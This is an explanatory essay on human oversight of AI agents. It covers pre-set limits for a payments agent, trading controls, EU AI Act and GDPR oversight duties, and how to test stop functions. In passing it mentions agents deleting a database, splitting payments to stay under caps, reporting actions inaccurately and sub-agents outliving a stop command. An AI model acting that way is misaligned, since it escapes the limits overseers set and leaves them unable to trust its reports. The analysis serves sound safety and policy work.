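
No one reviews the errors that the filter misses. At a 17% miss rate, the payments company would miss a wrong payment about every three days, or about 85 in a working year, at a cost of €170,000. The reviewer's record would not show these misses, because the reviewer could answer every alarm promptly and correctly and the dashboard would list no open cases.

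Spot checks won't find many of these payments, because only about 1 in 1,200 unflagged payments is wrong. A reviewer who read 20 a day, chosen at random, would see a wrong one roughly every 58 working days and, at a 60% detection rate, would approve it about 40% of the time. Planted errors are more useful, as they are for testing reviewers. A company that runs 100 fake wrong payments through the filter learns within a day roughly what share of that kind the filter misses. Fixed limits on what the agent may pay also apply even when the filter misses an error.

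The company depends on people outside the workflow to catch the kinds of errors nobody thought to plant. The real supplier will eventually ask why its invoice is unpaid, but probably weeks after the company's 30-minute window to recall the money has closed.

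## Limits set before the agent acts

A limit in force when the agent starts can prevent some errors that a supervisor would otherwise have to catch. If the harness blocks payments to any account that a person hasn't confirmed, the fraudster's email does no damage, even if nobody is watching.

When a limit is set in advance, no one has to react as fast as the agent acts. A person can spend a week deciding on the limit and consulting others, and the harness then applies it in a fraction of a second. The drawback is that this person, like the one who approves the agent's plan, decides before most of the evidence exists.

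### Control, oversight and the written agenda

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which acts before or during a run to prevent a failure, from oversight, which detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent harm only if someone also has control, since an alarm about a payment is useless if nobody can hold the payment. Control requires either a person who judges in real time what to allow or limits that someone has defined in advance. A car's fuel injection is too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers define its limits in advance, which works because they know the system thoroughly. Limits would be enough without any human oversight only if designers had a formal description of every relevant situation, and nobody has one for an agent that reads suppliers' emails.

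*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) is a philosophical account of what a person can usefully decide in advance when no such description exists. It argues that reacting to an agent's behaviour is never enough. Checking every action leaves little point in delegating the work, but if a person checks only the overall pattern, the harm may already be done when the pattern appears.

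In one example, the leader of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on them. The leader cares about mentoring and would have objected to this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

Baum and colleagues build on a theory of meaningful human control, according to which a system is under control only if its behavior would change with the relevant human reasons. Some of these reasons concern the immediate action, such as braking now for a pedestrian. Others are more distant, such as wanting to arrive safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to the traffic without responding to the wish for a safe journey. A supervisor who approves single actions deals mostly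 with immediate reasons, so the distant ones have to be in place before the agent starts.

The proposed tool is a "normative agenda", a document that states the purposes of the work, the boundaries of the agent's authority, what to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when to escalate. The research leader might write that students take priority over journalists. After the run, the leader compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next run. This is called "anticipatory oversight", but in Manheim and Homewood's terms the boundaries work as control and the later comparison as oversight.

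Baum and colleagues argue for what oversight should be but don't test it experimentally. There is some evidence that early decisions matter. In the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. They list task contracts, fixed before the work starts, among the controls that would have applied to most of the failures, but nobody repeated the runs with the controls in place.

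### What each kind of limit can do

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Actions the task doesn't need, such as deleting a database | Setup, and a request to a person when the task needs more | Harm done through permitted actions |
| Spending and step limits | Losses that grow as an agent repeats an error | Work stops on unusually busy days | One small or cheap action that does all the damage |
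| Test environments | Damage to real data during trials | Building and updating a realistic copy | Conditions that the copy lacks |
| Staged release | A new fault affecting all the work at once | Slower introduction | Rare events, and faults that appear only at full scale |
| Delayed commitment | Effects that become final before anyone looks | Waiting | Errors that show no sign during the delay |
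| Automatic halts | Further harm while people look for the cause | False alarms and half-finished work | Harm that doesn't change the measured quantity |

Of these limits, permissions have the widest support. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes "least privilege" the first of its ten principles for managing agents. An agent should have only the access its current task requires, and any extension should need explicit authorisation. The payments agent could therefore read the supplier file but not change an account number in it. The report also describes Anthropic's argument for restricting access to files and to the network together, because a hijacked agent can use either one, if left open, to get around the restriction on the other.

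A permission that excluded deletion would have helped PocketOS, and so would the 48-hour delay that Railway later added. A step limit would not have, because the agent deleted the database in a single call. Summer Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a small inbox but failed on a large one, which shows the weakness of test environments.

Automatic halts can happen in stages. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by slowing the agent's tool calls, then cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. They also report that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, advises running the kill switch on infrastructure that the agent can't alter.

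### How stock markets limit automated trading

Stock exchanges have used limits of this kind for years, because trading programs can do a lot of damage before anyone reads an alert. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or appear to be erroneous, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010).

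According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker sets a total credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. Before each order reaches the exchange, software compares it with these totals and with limits on price and size, checks whether it is a duplicate, and rejects it if it fails any check. The checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps to execute the order, even if a person typed it in.

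People use their judgement when they set the thresholds. A broker must be able to show why it chose a threshold and how it limits the broker's losses, and must keep checking that the threshold still makes sense. Only the broker may raise a limit that a customer reaches during the day. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

Knight Capital's runaway orders came less than two years after the rule, and the firm later settled charges of violating it. An effective capital limit would have stopped the orders once Knight's holdings reached a size the firm had chosen beforehand, without anyone having to diagnose the problem.

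A limit is much weaker if people can override it. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's British trading arm mistakenly entered an order for a basket of shares worth $444 billion. The Bank of England's *Final Notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* reports that the order produced 711 alerts. Of these, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override. A pop-up listed them all but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling down. The firm had no hard block on an order's total value. The FCA, the British financial regulator that fined the firm £27.8 million, said such a block would have kept the whole basket out of the market. The firm's live monitoring was also too slow to escalate the alerts. The trades coincided with a drop in some European share indices that lasted a few minutes.

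Even a hard limit depends on how it is set. *Market Access Rule*, from the US broker regulator FINRA, lists faults FINRA has found at firms, including unreasonable capital thresholds and price checks that exempt certain types of order.

Circuit breakers address problems that pre-trade limits have not prevented. The investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains that they halt trading when prices move too far.

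| What stops | Trigger | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| One stock | The price reaches the edge of its permitted band and doesn't return within 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| All US stocks | The S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| All US stocks | The index falls 13% | 15 minutes |
| All US stocks | The index falls 20% | The rest of the day |

The price band for a single stock is set around its average price over the preceding five minutes, and for most stocks it extends 5%, 10% or 20% above and below that average. From 3:25 pm, market-wide falls of 7% and 13% no longer halt trading.

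The halts used to be longer. Rules approved in 1998 generally stopped trading for an hour after a 10% fall in the Dow Jones average and for two hours after a 20% fall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. A halt is meant to give investors "time to absorb information" and make decisions, as the president of the New York Stock Exchange puts it in IFLR's *PRIMER*. Fifteen minutes may be enough for traders already at their desks, but an agent's supervisor may need that long just to find the right part of the trace.

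It is hard to measure whether the halts calm markets. They stopped US trading on four days in March 2020, as TD Ameritrade notes, but nobody can observe how prices would have moved without them. Halts also have a known side effect, which economists call the magnet effect. As prices approach the trigger, investors who fear being unable to sell hurry to do so, which makes the halt more likely. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it ended trading early on two of its four days in use. The magnet effect may have contributed to those early closes, though prices might have fallen sharply anyway.

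A supervisor who knows that a limit is close can rush work through before the agent stops. The agent may also split or reorder payments to stay below a threshold if its goal is to finish them all. A company therefore has reason to review activity just below a limit as well as the cases that reach it.

### What 86 deployed systems do

Companies that run agents already rely heavily on limits. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed the 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

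Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 of them had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. An agent that checks insurance coverage, for example, always looks up the policy, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Another agent, which investigates software faults, can read the live system but only writes reports for engineers. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent worked only in a test environment where automatic checks examined its output. Many teams released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes would do less harm and experts were close by.

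These figures are imprecise. Even with a random sample of 60, the 95% confidence interval around 68% would run from about 56% to 79%, and this sample wasn't random, since the respondents came from conferences, an online course and professional networks. The data are also from 2025, and agents have since become capable of much longer runs. A low step count doesn't show good oversight, because an assistant that answers an employee's question in three steps and waits for the next one has a low count even if the employee never checks an answer. The teams also gave reasons for their limits that had little to do with safety, such as response time and the unpredictability of agents' plans.

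### Matching oversight to risk and reversibility

A uniform limit of ten steps applies equally to reading a file and sending money. The last of the ten principles in the Singapore Consensus is more selective. Bengio and colleagues accept that people can't approve every action in a long run, and want human decisions at defined points that depend on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite guidance from a Singapore government agency that would require approval when the stakes are high, when an action is irreversible, when the agent behaves unusually, and at boundaries the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

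For the payments company, this could mean that the agent reads invoices without approval, payments to known suppliers go out after a delay, and a person decides on every change of bank details. Baum and colleagues would also give the agent the reasons behind these rules, to guide it in cases they don't cover.

One difficulty with the principle is that an action's reversibility can change during the run. With the merged supplier records, later payments left much less time to undo the error. A company that rates each action separately would have put merging the records in the safest class.

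The other difficulty is with graduated autonomy, in which an agent earns fewer checks through a good record. If an agent makes 3,000 payments without an error, the company can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the payments are independent and someone has checked them all. At 400 payments a day, that takes seven and a half working days. But if fraudsters write only once a month, the agent may not have encountered one yet. Its record is good evidence of how it handles routine invoices but almost no evidence of how it handles fraud, so the company should relax the checks on routine invoices and keep the fraud checks.

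### The payments workflow, redesigned

Suppose the average payment is €2,000, so the agent pays out €800,000 on a normal day. The company now makes three changes:

- **Approved payees.** The harness pays a supplier only at the account listed for that supplier. The agent can't edit the list, and a person changes an entry only after phoning the supplier on a number already on file.
- **Daily cap.** The harness stops accepting payments and freezes those still waiting once the day's total reaches €1 million.
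- **Two-hour hold.** Each payment waits two hours before it goes to the bank, and any accountant can cancel it during that time.

The supervisor now has two and a half hours to stop a payment, counting the bank's 30-minute recall period. At any moment about 100 payments are on hold and another 25 can be recalled.

| Error | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster's bank details | A person can recall the payment for 30 minutes | The harness blocks the payment unless someone approved the new account without a proper check |
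| A duplicate invoice | A person can recall the payment for 30 minutes | A person can cancel it for two hours, then recall it for 30 minutes |
| The batch of 60 with shifted account numbers, noticed after five minutes | One person can recall 13 of the 30 sent | The harness blocks every payment |
| A faulty loop that makes a payment every ten seconds | Money leaves until someone notices | The cap stops the loop before any of its payments has left |
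| An inflated invoice, noticed at the end of the month | Too late | Too late |

The payee list stops the shifted batch only because it pairs each supplier with an account. A list of approved account numbers alone would have let all 60 payments through, because each went to another genuine supplier's account.

The cap stops the fast loop in time because payments are held before they go to the bank. If the loop starts first thing in the morning, it reaches the €1 million cap after 500 payments, or 83 minutes, when even the first payment is still on hold. A loop half as fast takes 167 minutes. By then 140 payments have gone to the bank, and 50 of them went too long ago to recall, which costs €100,000. On an ordinary day the cap doesn't stop the two wrong payments, because the total stays well below it.

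The hold also helps when the reviewers are busy. With 28 escalations an hour and 30 minutes to reach each one, the two reviewers got to 38% of cases too late. With two hours, the same queueing formula gives about 2%, even without using the recall period.

More time doesn't help a reviewer who sees nothing wrong. The hold also delays some of the evidence, because a supplier can't report a second payment that hasn't arrived. The company has to find its own evidence during those two hours, for instance by comparing held payments by supplier and amount every hour, which would probably reveal the duplicate.

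The value of the hold depends on how many errors come to light in the extra time. If a tenth of wrong payments are caught in that time, the hold saves €400 a day. Each late payment costs €20, so the hold saves more than it costs if it delays fewer than 20 payments a day past their due date. About 100 payments a day enter the hold in the last two hours of work and would go out the next morning. Few of them would have to be late if the agent started on each invoice a day earlier.

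### Can anyone specify an open-ended task in advance?

One objection is that nobody can list everything an agent should and shouldn't do when the task is as open as managing someone's correspondence. Baum and colleagues agree, pointing out that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. The research leader may let the agent decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Their agenda therefore has to be explicit and open to revision, but it doesn't have to be complete.

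This reply works for errors that are tolerable once. The leader notices that students are losing out, changes the agenda and apologises. But each revision comes after an unforeseen error, which may be too late if the agent has deleted a database or leaked a manuscript. Baum and colleagues accept that organisations should therefore put off deploying a high-risk agent if it can't be overseen in the way they describe.

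The reply also depends on people who write clear rules and read the results. In Yan's experiment, most participants chose "ask" over a firm rule. An overworked supervisor may also skim the weekly review as readily as an approval prompt. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a documented agenda and regular inspections can turn into a ritual that satisfies regulators and changes nothing. Citigroup's pop-up window is an example from finance of a control that did little.

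Many useful limits don't require anyone to describe the task. A spending cap, a ban on deletion and a two-hour hold restrict the effects of an agent's actions, whatever its reasons for acting. These limits don't ensure that the agent's work is correct, but they can keep an unforeseen mistake small or reversible.

### Do tight limits remove the benefit of autonomy?

The other objection, which is true of some limits, is that an agent that keeps stopping saves little work. If each payment takes five steps and the agent needs a person after every ten, the payments company faces 200 interruptions a day, one every two minutes and 24 seconds. The accountant would hardly have time for anything else and would probably soon approve without reading.

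The redesigned workflow takes much less staff time. If five suppliers a day are new or change their bank details, and each phone check takes ten minutes, the checks take 50 minutes a day, a small fraction of the time needed to read every payment. It saves time because the payee list requires a person's attention only when something unusual happens, while the cap and the hold let the agent carry on with other work.

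Delay is also less of a problem than one might expect. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and teams they interviewed said agents this slow were still ten times faster than people. But these figures cover only deployed systems. Projects that were not worth running under tight limits would be missing, so the survey can't show how much useful work the limits prevent.

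A company will rarely get its limits right the first time, and it will usually notice a limit that is too tight sooner than one that is too loose. The harness can record every payment that a tight limit stops, and the unpaid supplier will soon ask about it. A loose limit produces no complaints until it fails to stop a loss. If the company adjusts its limits only in response to complaints, they will become looser over time, so it should also test them regularly with planted errors that they are supposed to stop.

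## What the law expects of the overseer

The company in the payments example can largely decide how to supervise its agent. But the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will make human oversight compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including agents that do more sensitive work such as choosing between job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign that oversight to suitable people.

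Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

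High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, so regulators will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under the second, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; a company's own financial losses are not listed. The third requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider must either build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The fourth lists what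 the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What can prevent it with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and deal with anomalies | The trace takes longer to read than the intervention window lasts |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness may not change how carefully people check |
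| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The agent's report may not match its actions |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Some actions become final within minutes or seconds |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Sub-agents and queued jobs may carry on |

Clause (b) is the weakest because it requires only awareness of the bias, not resistance to it. A provider might satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning, yet Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

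None of the clauses sets a deadline, unlike the Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon. A court could infer one from the word "effectively", since a stop button that works only after the harm is done is hardly effective. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, also doubt that some traditional tools will suit agents. A kill switch works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. The objection to kill switches applies mainly to automatic halts, since a person can press a stop button for a reason nobody foresaw.

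Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers in only one case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. Law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt where EU or national law considers this disproportionate. If each reviewer caught 60% of wrong matches and their mistakes were independent, the two together would catch 84%. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably smaller.

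### What the deployer has to do

The Act sets out few duties for the overseer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who understands the agent but needs a manager's permission to stop it therefore lacks the required authority, at least when the manager is hard to reach.

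In practice, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is, so many companies use someone they already had. But an accountant who paid the suppliers before the agent did may be the best person available, if the company also gives them time for oversight.

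Gardhouse and colleagues see a larger gap, arguing that providers must design oversight measures but deployers don't have to put them into practice. In their reading, the duty to follow the provider's instructions doesn't clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements, and the duty to monitor requires only passive observation and suspension. The wording of Article 26 gives some reason to doubt this, because it leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which assumes that they will implement those measures.

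### Which agents the rules cover

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list.

| System | Likely classification | Reason |
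|---|---|---|
| An agent that sifts job applications | High-risk | Annex III lists recruitment |
| An agent that scores individuals for credit | High-risk | Annex III lists this use |
| An agent that scores companies, using only business data | Not high-risk | The listed use concerns natural persons |
| An agent designed and sold only to pay suppliers | Not high-risk | No listed use |
| A general-purpose agent sold without consistent limits on its use | High-risk | Its intended purpose is taken to include high-risk uses |
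| An autonomous weapon | Outside the Act | The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes |

Under the draft, a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk unless the provider clearly limits the agent's use in all its materials, even if a customer uses it only to pay invoices. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't help if the provider's marketing promotes high-risk uses. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out that a customer who turns an ordinary agent into one that sifts CVs may become a provider, with the duty to design for oversight.

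A company can't avoid the rules by having a person approve the system's results, because the European Commission considers only the system's intended purpose, which approval doesn't change. Narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt if the system doesn't profile people, and the human's role can help show that a task is of this kind. A provider also can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among agents that would each be exempt, because under the draft, linked agents are assessed as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

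These guidelines are not binding, and the Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. They deal only with classification. The amended Act also provides for guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own advice on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

A European standard may prove more useful to engineers. DIN, the German standards body, opened the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to public comment from 7 August to 7 October. The part on human oversight has sections on the time available to react, cases in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overload, and testing for automation bias, none of which Article 14 spells out. If the EU adopts the draft as a harmonised standard, providers that follow it will be presumed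 to comply with the requirements it covers.

### Human involvement in data-protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

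How much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated is open to interpretation. The *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, which European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, rule out token review and say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that an automated credit score from the agency SCHUFA can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides.

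The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, predates the Act but explains what such involvement requires. Reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to depart from it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated. An approval rate such as the 93% for Claude Code's permission prompts would therefore be a reason to check how reviewers reached their decisions, but wouldn't be enough to show that their involvement wasn't meaningful.

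Neither regulator accepts a rubber stamp as human involvement, but the rules for solely automated decisions differ between the EU and the UK. The EU restricts them unless an exception applies. The UK now allows most of them, provided that people learn about the decision and can comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. EU law may also change, as the Commission's proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the amendments to the AI Act took effect.

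Under the GDPR, a company that meaningfully involves a person in a decision escapes the special rules for automated decisions, which gives it a reason to exaggerate what the person does. The AI Act instead requires the company to show that human oversight is possible, and involving a person does not change how the system is classified.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that such rules can do harm. His 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that require or recommend oversight. Green argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies assign them, because they defer to algorithms or override them at the wrong times. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when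 something goes wrong. An oversight rule can therefore lead an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject.

Green proposes that institutions carry the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

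The experiments on reviewers support the first step, though not in its strongest form. People who approved every action in Yan's test blocked about 60% of overreach, which is far from reliable but can be worthwhile. The second step is harder to test, since nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected without an oversight rule. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, makes the related criticism that the Act relies on oversight without evidence that it works. Green's objection applies less to the Act than to the GDPR, because adding a human doesn't stop a system from being classed as high-risk. But the Act doesn't explicitly require the empirical proof that Green wants.

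The proposal requires a difficult comparison between the overseen algorithm and officials working alone. An algorithm with weak oversight may still make fewer mistakes than the officials, so testing only the overseer could lead an agency to reject an improvement. Differences between reviewers and tasks also suggest that laboratory results transfer poorly, so an agency would have to test its own staff on its own cases, perhaps in a pilot where the system's decisions have no effect. Private companies have no electorate to approve their plans, so a regulator would have to do that.

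### Reasons to keep a human reviewer

There are reasons to have human reviewers even if they miss many errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 article, Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several roles a person may have, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, and being accountable. They want lawmakers to specify the intended role, because a person suited to one may be useless in another.

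One reason to have a manager approve the rules for a hiring agent is that someone is then responsible for them. The manager can be asked to defend the rules, whereas the agent's explanation may have little to do with why it acted. But approval makes the manager responsible only if they could have refused and knew enough to do so.

Contestability is a better argument, in part because it doesn't depend on speed. A rejected applicant can tell a reviewer that the agent misread a foreign qualification and supply evidence the agent lacked, and the reviewer has days to consider it. Review comes too late for an agent's irreversible actions, but many decisions about people, such as refusing a benefit, can be corrected afterwards, with some harm to the person.

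People can also recognise when a rule produces an absurd result in a case its designers never imagined. But they do this inconsistently, and a reviewer who sees only a confirmation prompt may not learn that the case is unusual. This ability is therefore a reason to give people difficult cases and enough information to judge them, but a much weaker reason to require routine approvals.

### The moral crumple zone

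A reviewer who is present mainly to be accountable may be held accountable for things they couldn't prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in the 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

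One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Believing the valve was closed, the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Many accounts blame the accident on human error, although the display had misled the operators.

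The operator in the Tempe crash later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. She is an imperfect example of Elish's concept, because a driver watching the road would have had time to brake. The concept fits best where the person had no realistic chance of preventing the harm. Gaube and colleagues describe how an organisation can put people in this position by giving them the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so, which creates an illusion of human control.

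### Who should answer for a failure

A sensible starting point is to hold each party responsible for what it could control. If a fraudulent payment leaves the payments company, who should answer for it depends on why nobody stopped it.

| What happened | Who had the best chance to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer saw a warning about the new account, had time to phone the supplier and approved the payment without doing so | The reviewer |
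| One reviewer had to approve 400 payments a day | The company, as deployer |
| The stop command didn't reach a sub-agent, although the manual promised that it would | The developer |
| The manual disclosed this limitation and the company ignored it | The company |

Real cases will often involve more than one of these. Gardhouse and colleagues note that model developers usually have more technical expertise, while deployers know more about the setting where the agent works. Neither may be able to foresee a failure alone. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management to users, which works badly when the users lack practical control. A contract that makes the customer responsible for "reviewing all actions" could do this if the agent takes thousands of actions a day.

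The AI Act's fines mainly target organisations. Providers and deployers that neglect their duties face up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act doesn't settle who compensates a victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable, without proof of negligence, for damage from defective software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and certain damage to private property and data, so a business that loses €2,000 to a fraudster has to rely on its contract or on national law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

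When several parties share responsibility, each may blame the others. The law can reduce this risk by letting the victim claim the full amount from any liable party, which then recovers a share from the rest. The victim doesn't have to find out which component failed, and the companies have a reason to agree beforehand on who tests the stop function. An employer can likewise discipline a careless reviewer while still paying for the harm caused by understaffing.

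### A human, or meaningful human control

Governments have debated the same distinction for weapons. Someone who presses a button whenever a computer displays a target satisfies a rule that only requires a human. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate for a stricter standard. Under it, the operator must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person must actively start the attack, and those responsible must be accountable for the outcome. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado started the attack without much of this information.

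Instead of "meaningful control", the US directive on autonomy in weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows a weapon to select targets within limits a commander has set. Meaningful control may also allow this if the commander knows enough about the weapon and the area. It is hard to say how much knowledge is enough, and the vagueness of "meaningful control" may help explain why so many governments could support it.

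Governments began talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms-control treaty. In November 2026 they decided to begin developing rules.

### Evidence a regulator could demand

For civilian agents, a regulator could define "effective" oversight in measurable terms. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the choice between checklists, which take little effort but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments, which take more effort and depend on the setting. A regulator could reserve the experiments for agents that can do serious or irreversible harm.

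| Evidence | What to measure | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | The share of planted errors that reviewers stop, by type of error, and the share of good actions they refuse | An approval rate, or reviewers' confidence |
| Response time | The share of cases in which the decision takes effect within the intervention window, including on busy days | An average waiting time |
| Staffing | Reviewers' hours compared with the number of cases and the time each needs | An organisational chart |
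| Stop function | Whether all outside effects cease when someone stops the agent in the middle of its work | An acknowledgement on the screen |

A regulator can check these figures against one another. If the payments company claims that a person spends four minutes on each of 400 payments a day, it needs almost 27 hours of review daily, but if its records show one reviewer on an eight-hour shift, each payment gets at most 72 seconds. The regulator can do this without watching anyone, as long as the logs record when each case reached the reviewer and when the decision came. The six months of logs that Article 26 requires would help only if the provider designed the system to record those times.

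A company that chooses its own test errors has a reason to choose easy ones, so the regulator or an independent tester should choose at least some of the errors and keep them secret until after the test.

Two authorities may each hold part of the evidence on whether human oversight works. Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company developed both the agent and its underlying general-purpose model. It can order access to the system and require the company to keep data. National authorities supervise most of the businesses that use the agent. The AI Office might therefore test whether the stop button works, while a national authority checks whether someone is available to press it. They would need to exchange results to know whether a person could actually stop the agent.

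The stop function also needs more than one test, because a function that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single demonstration. After 59 independent tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the function fails less than 5% of the time under those conditions. For the payments agent, the tests should include active sub-agents, queued payments and a restart of the computer, and the tester should check the result in the bank's records.
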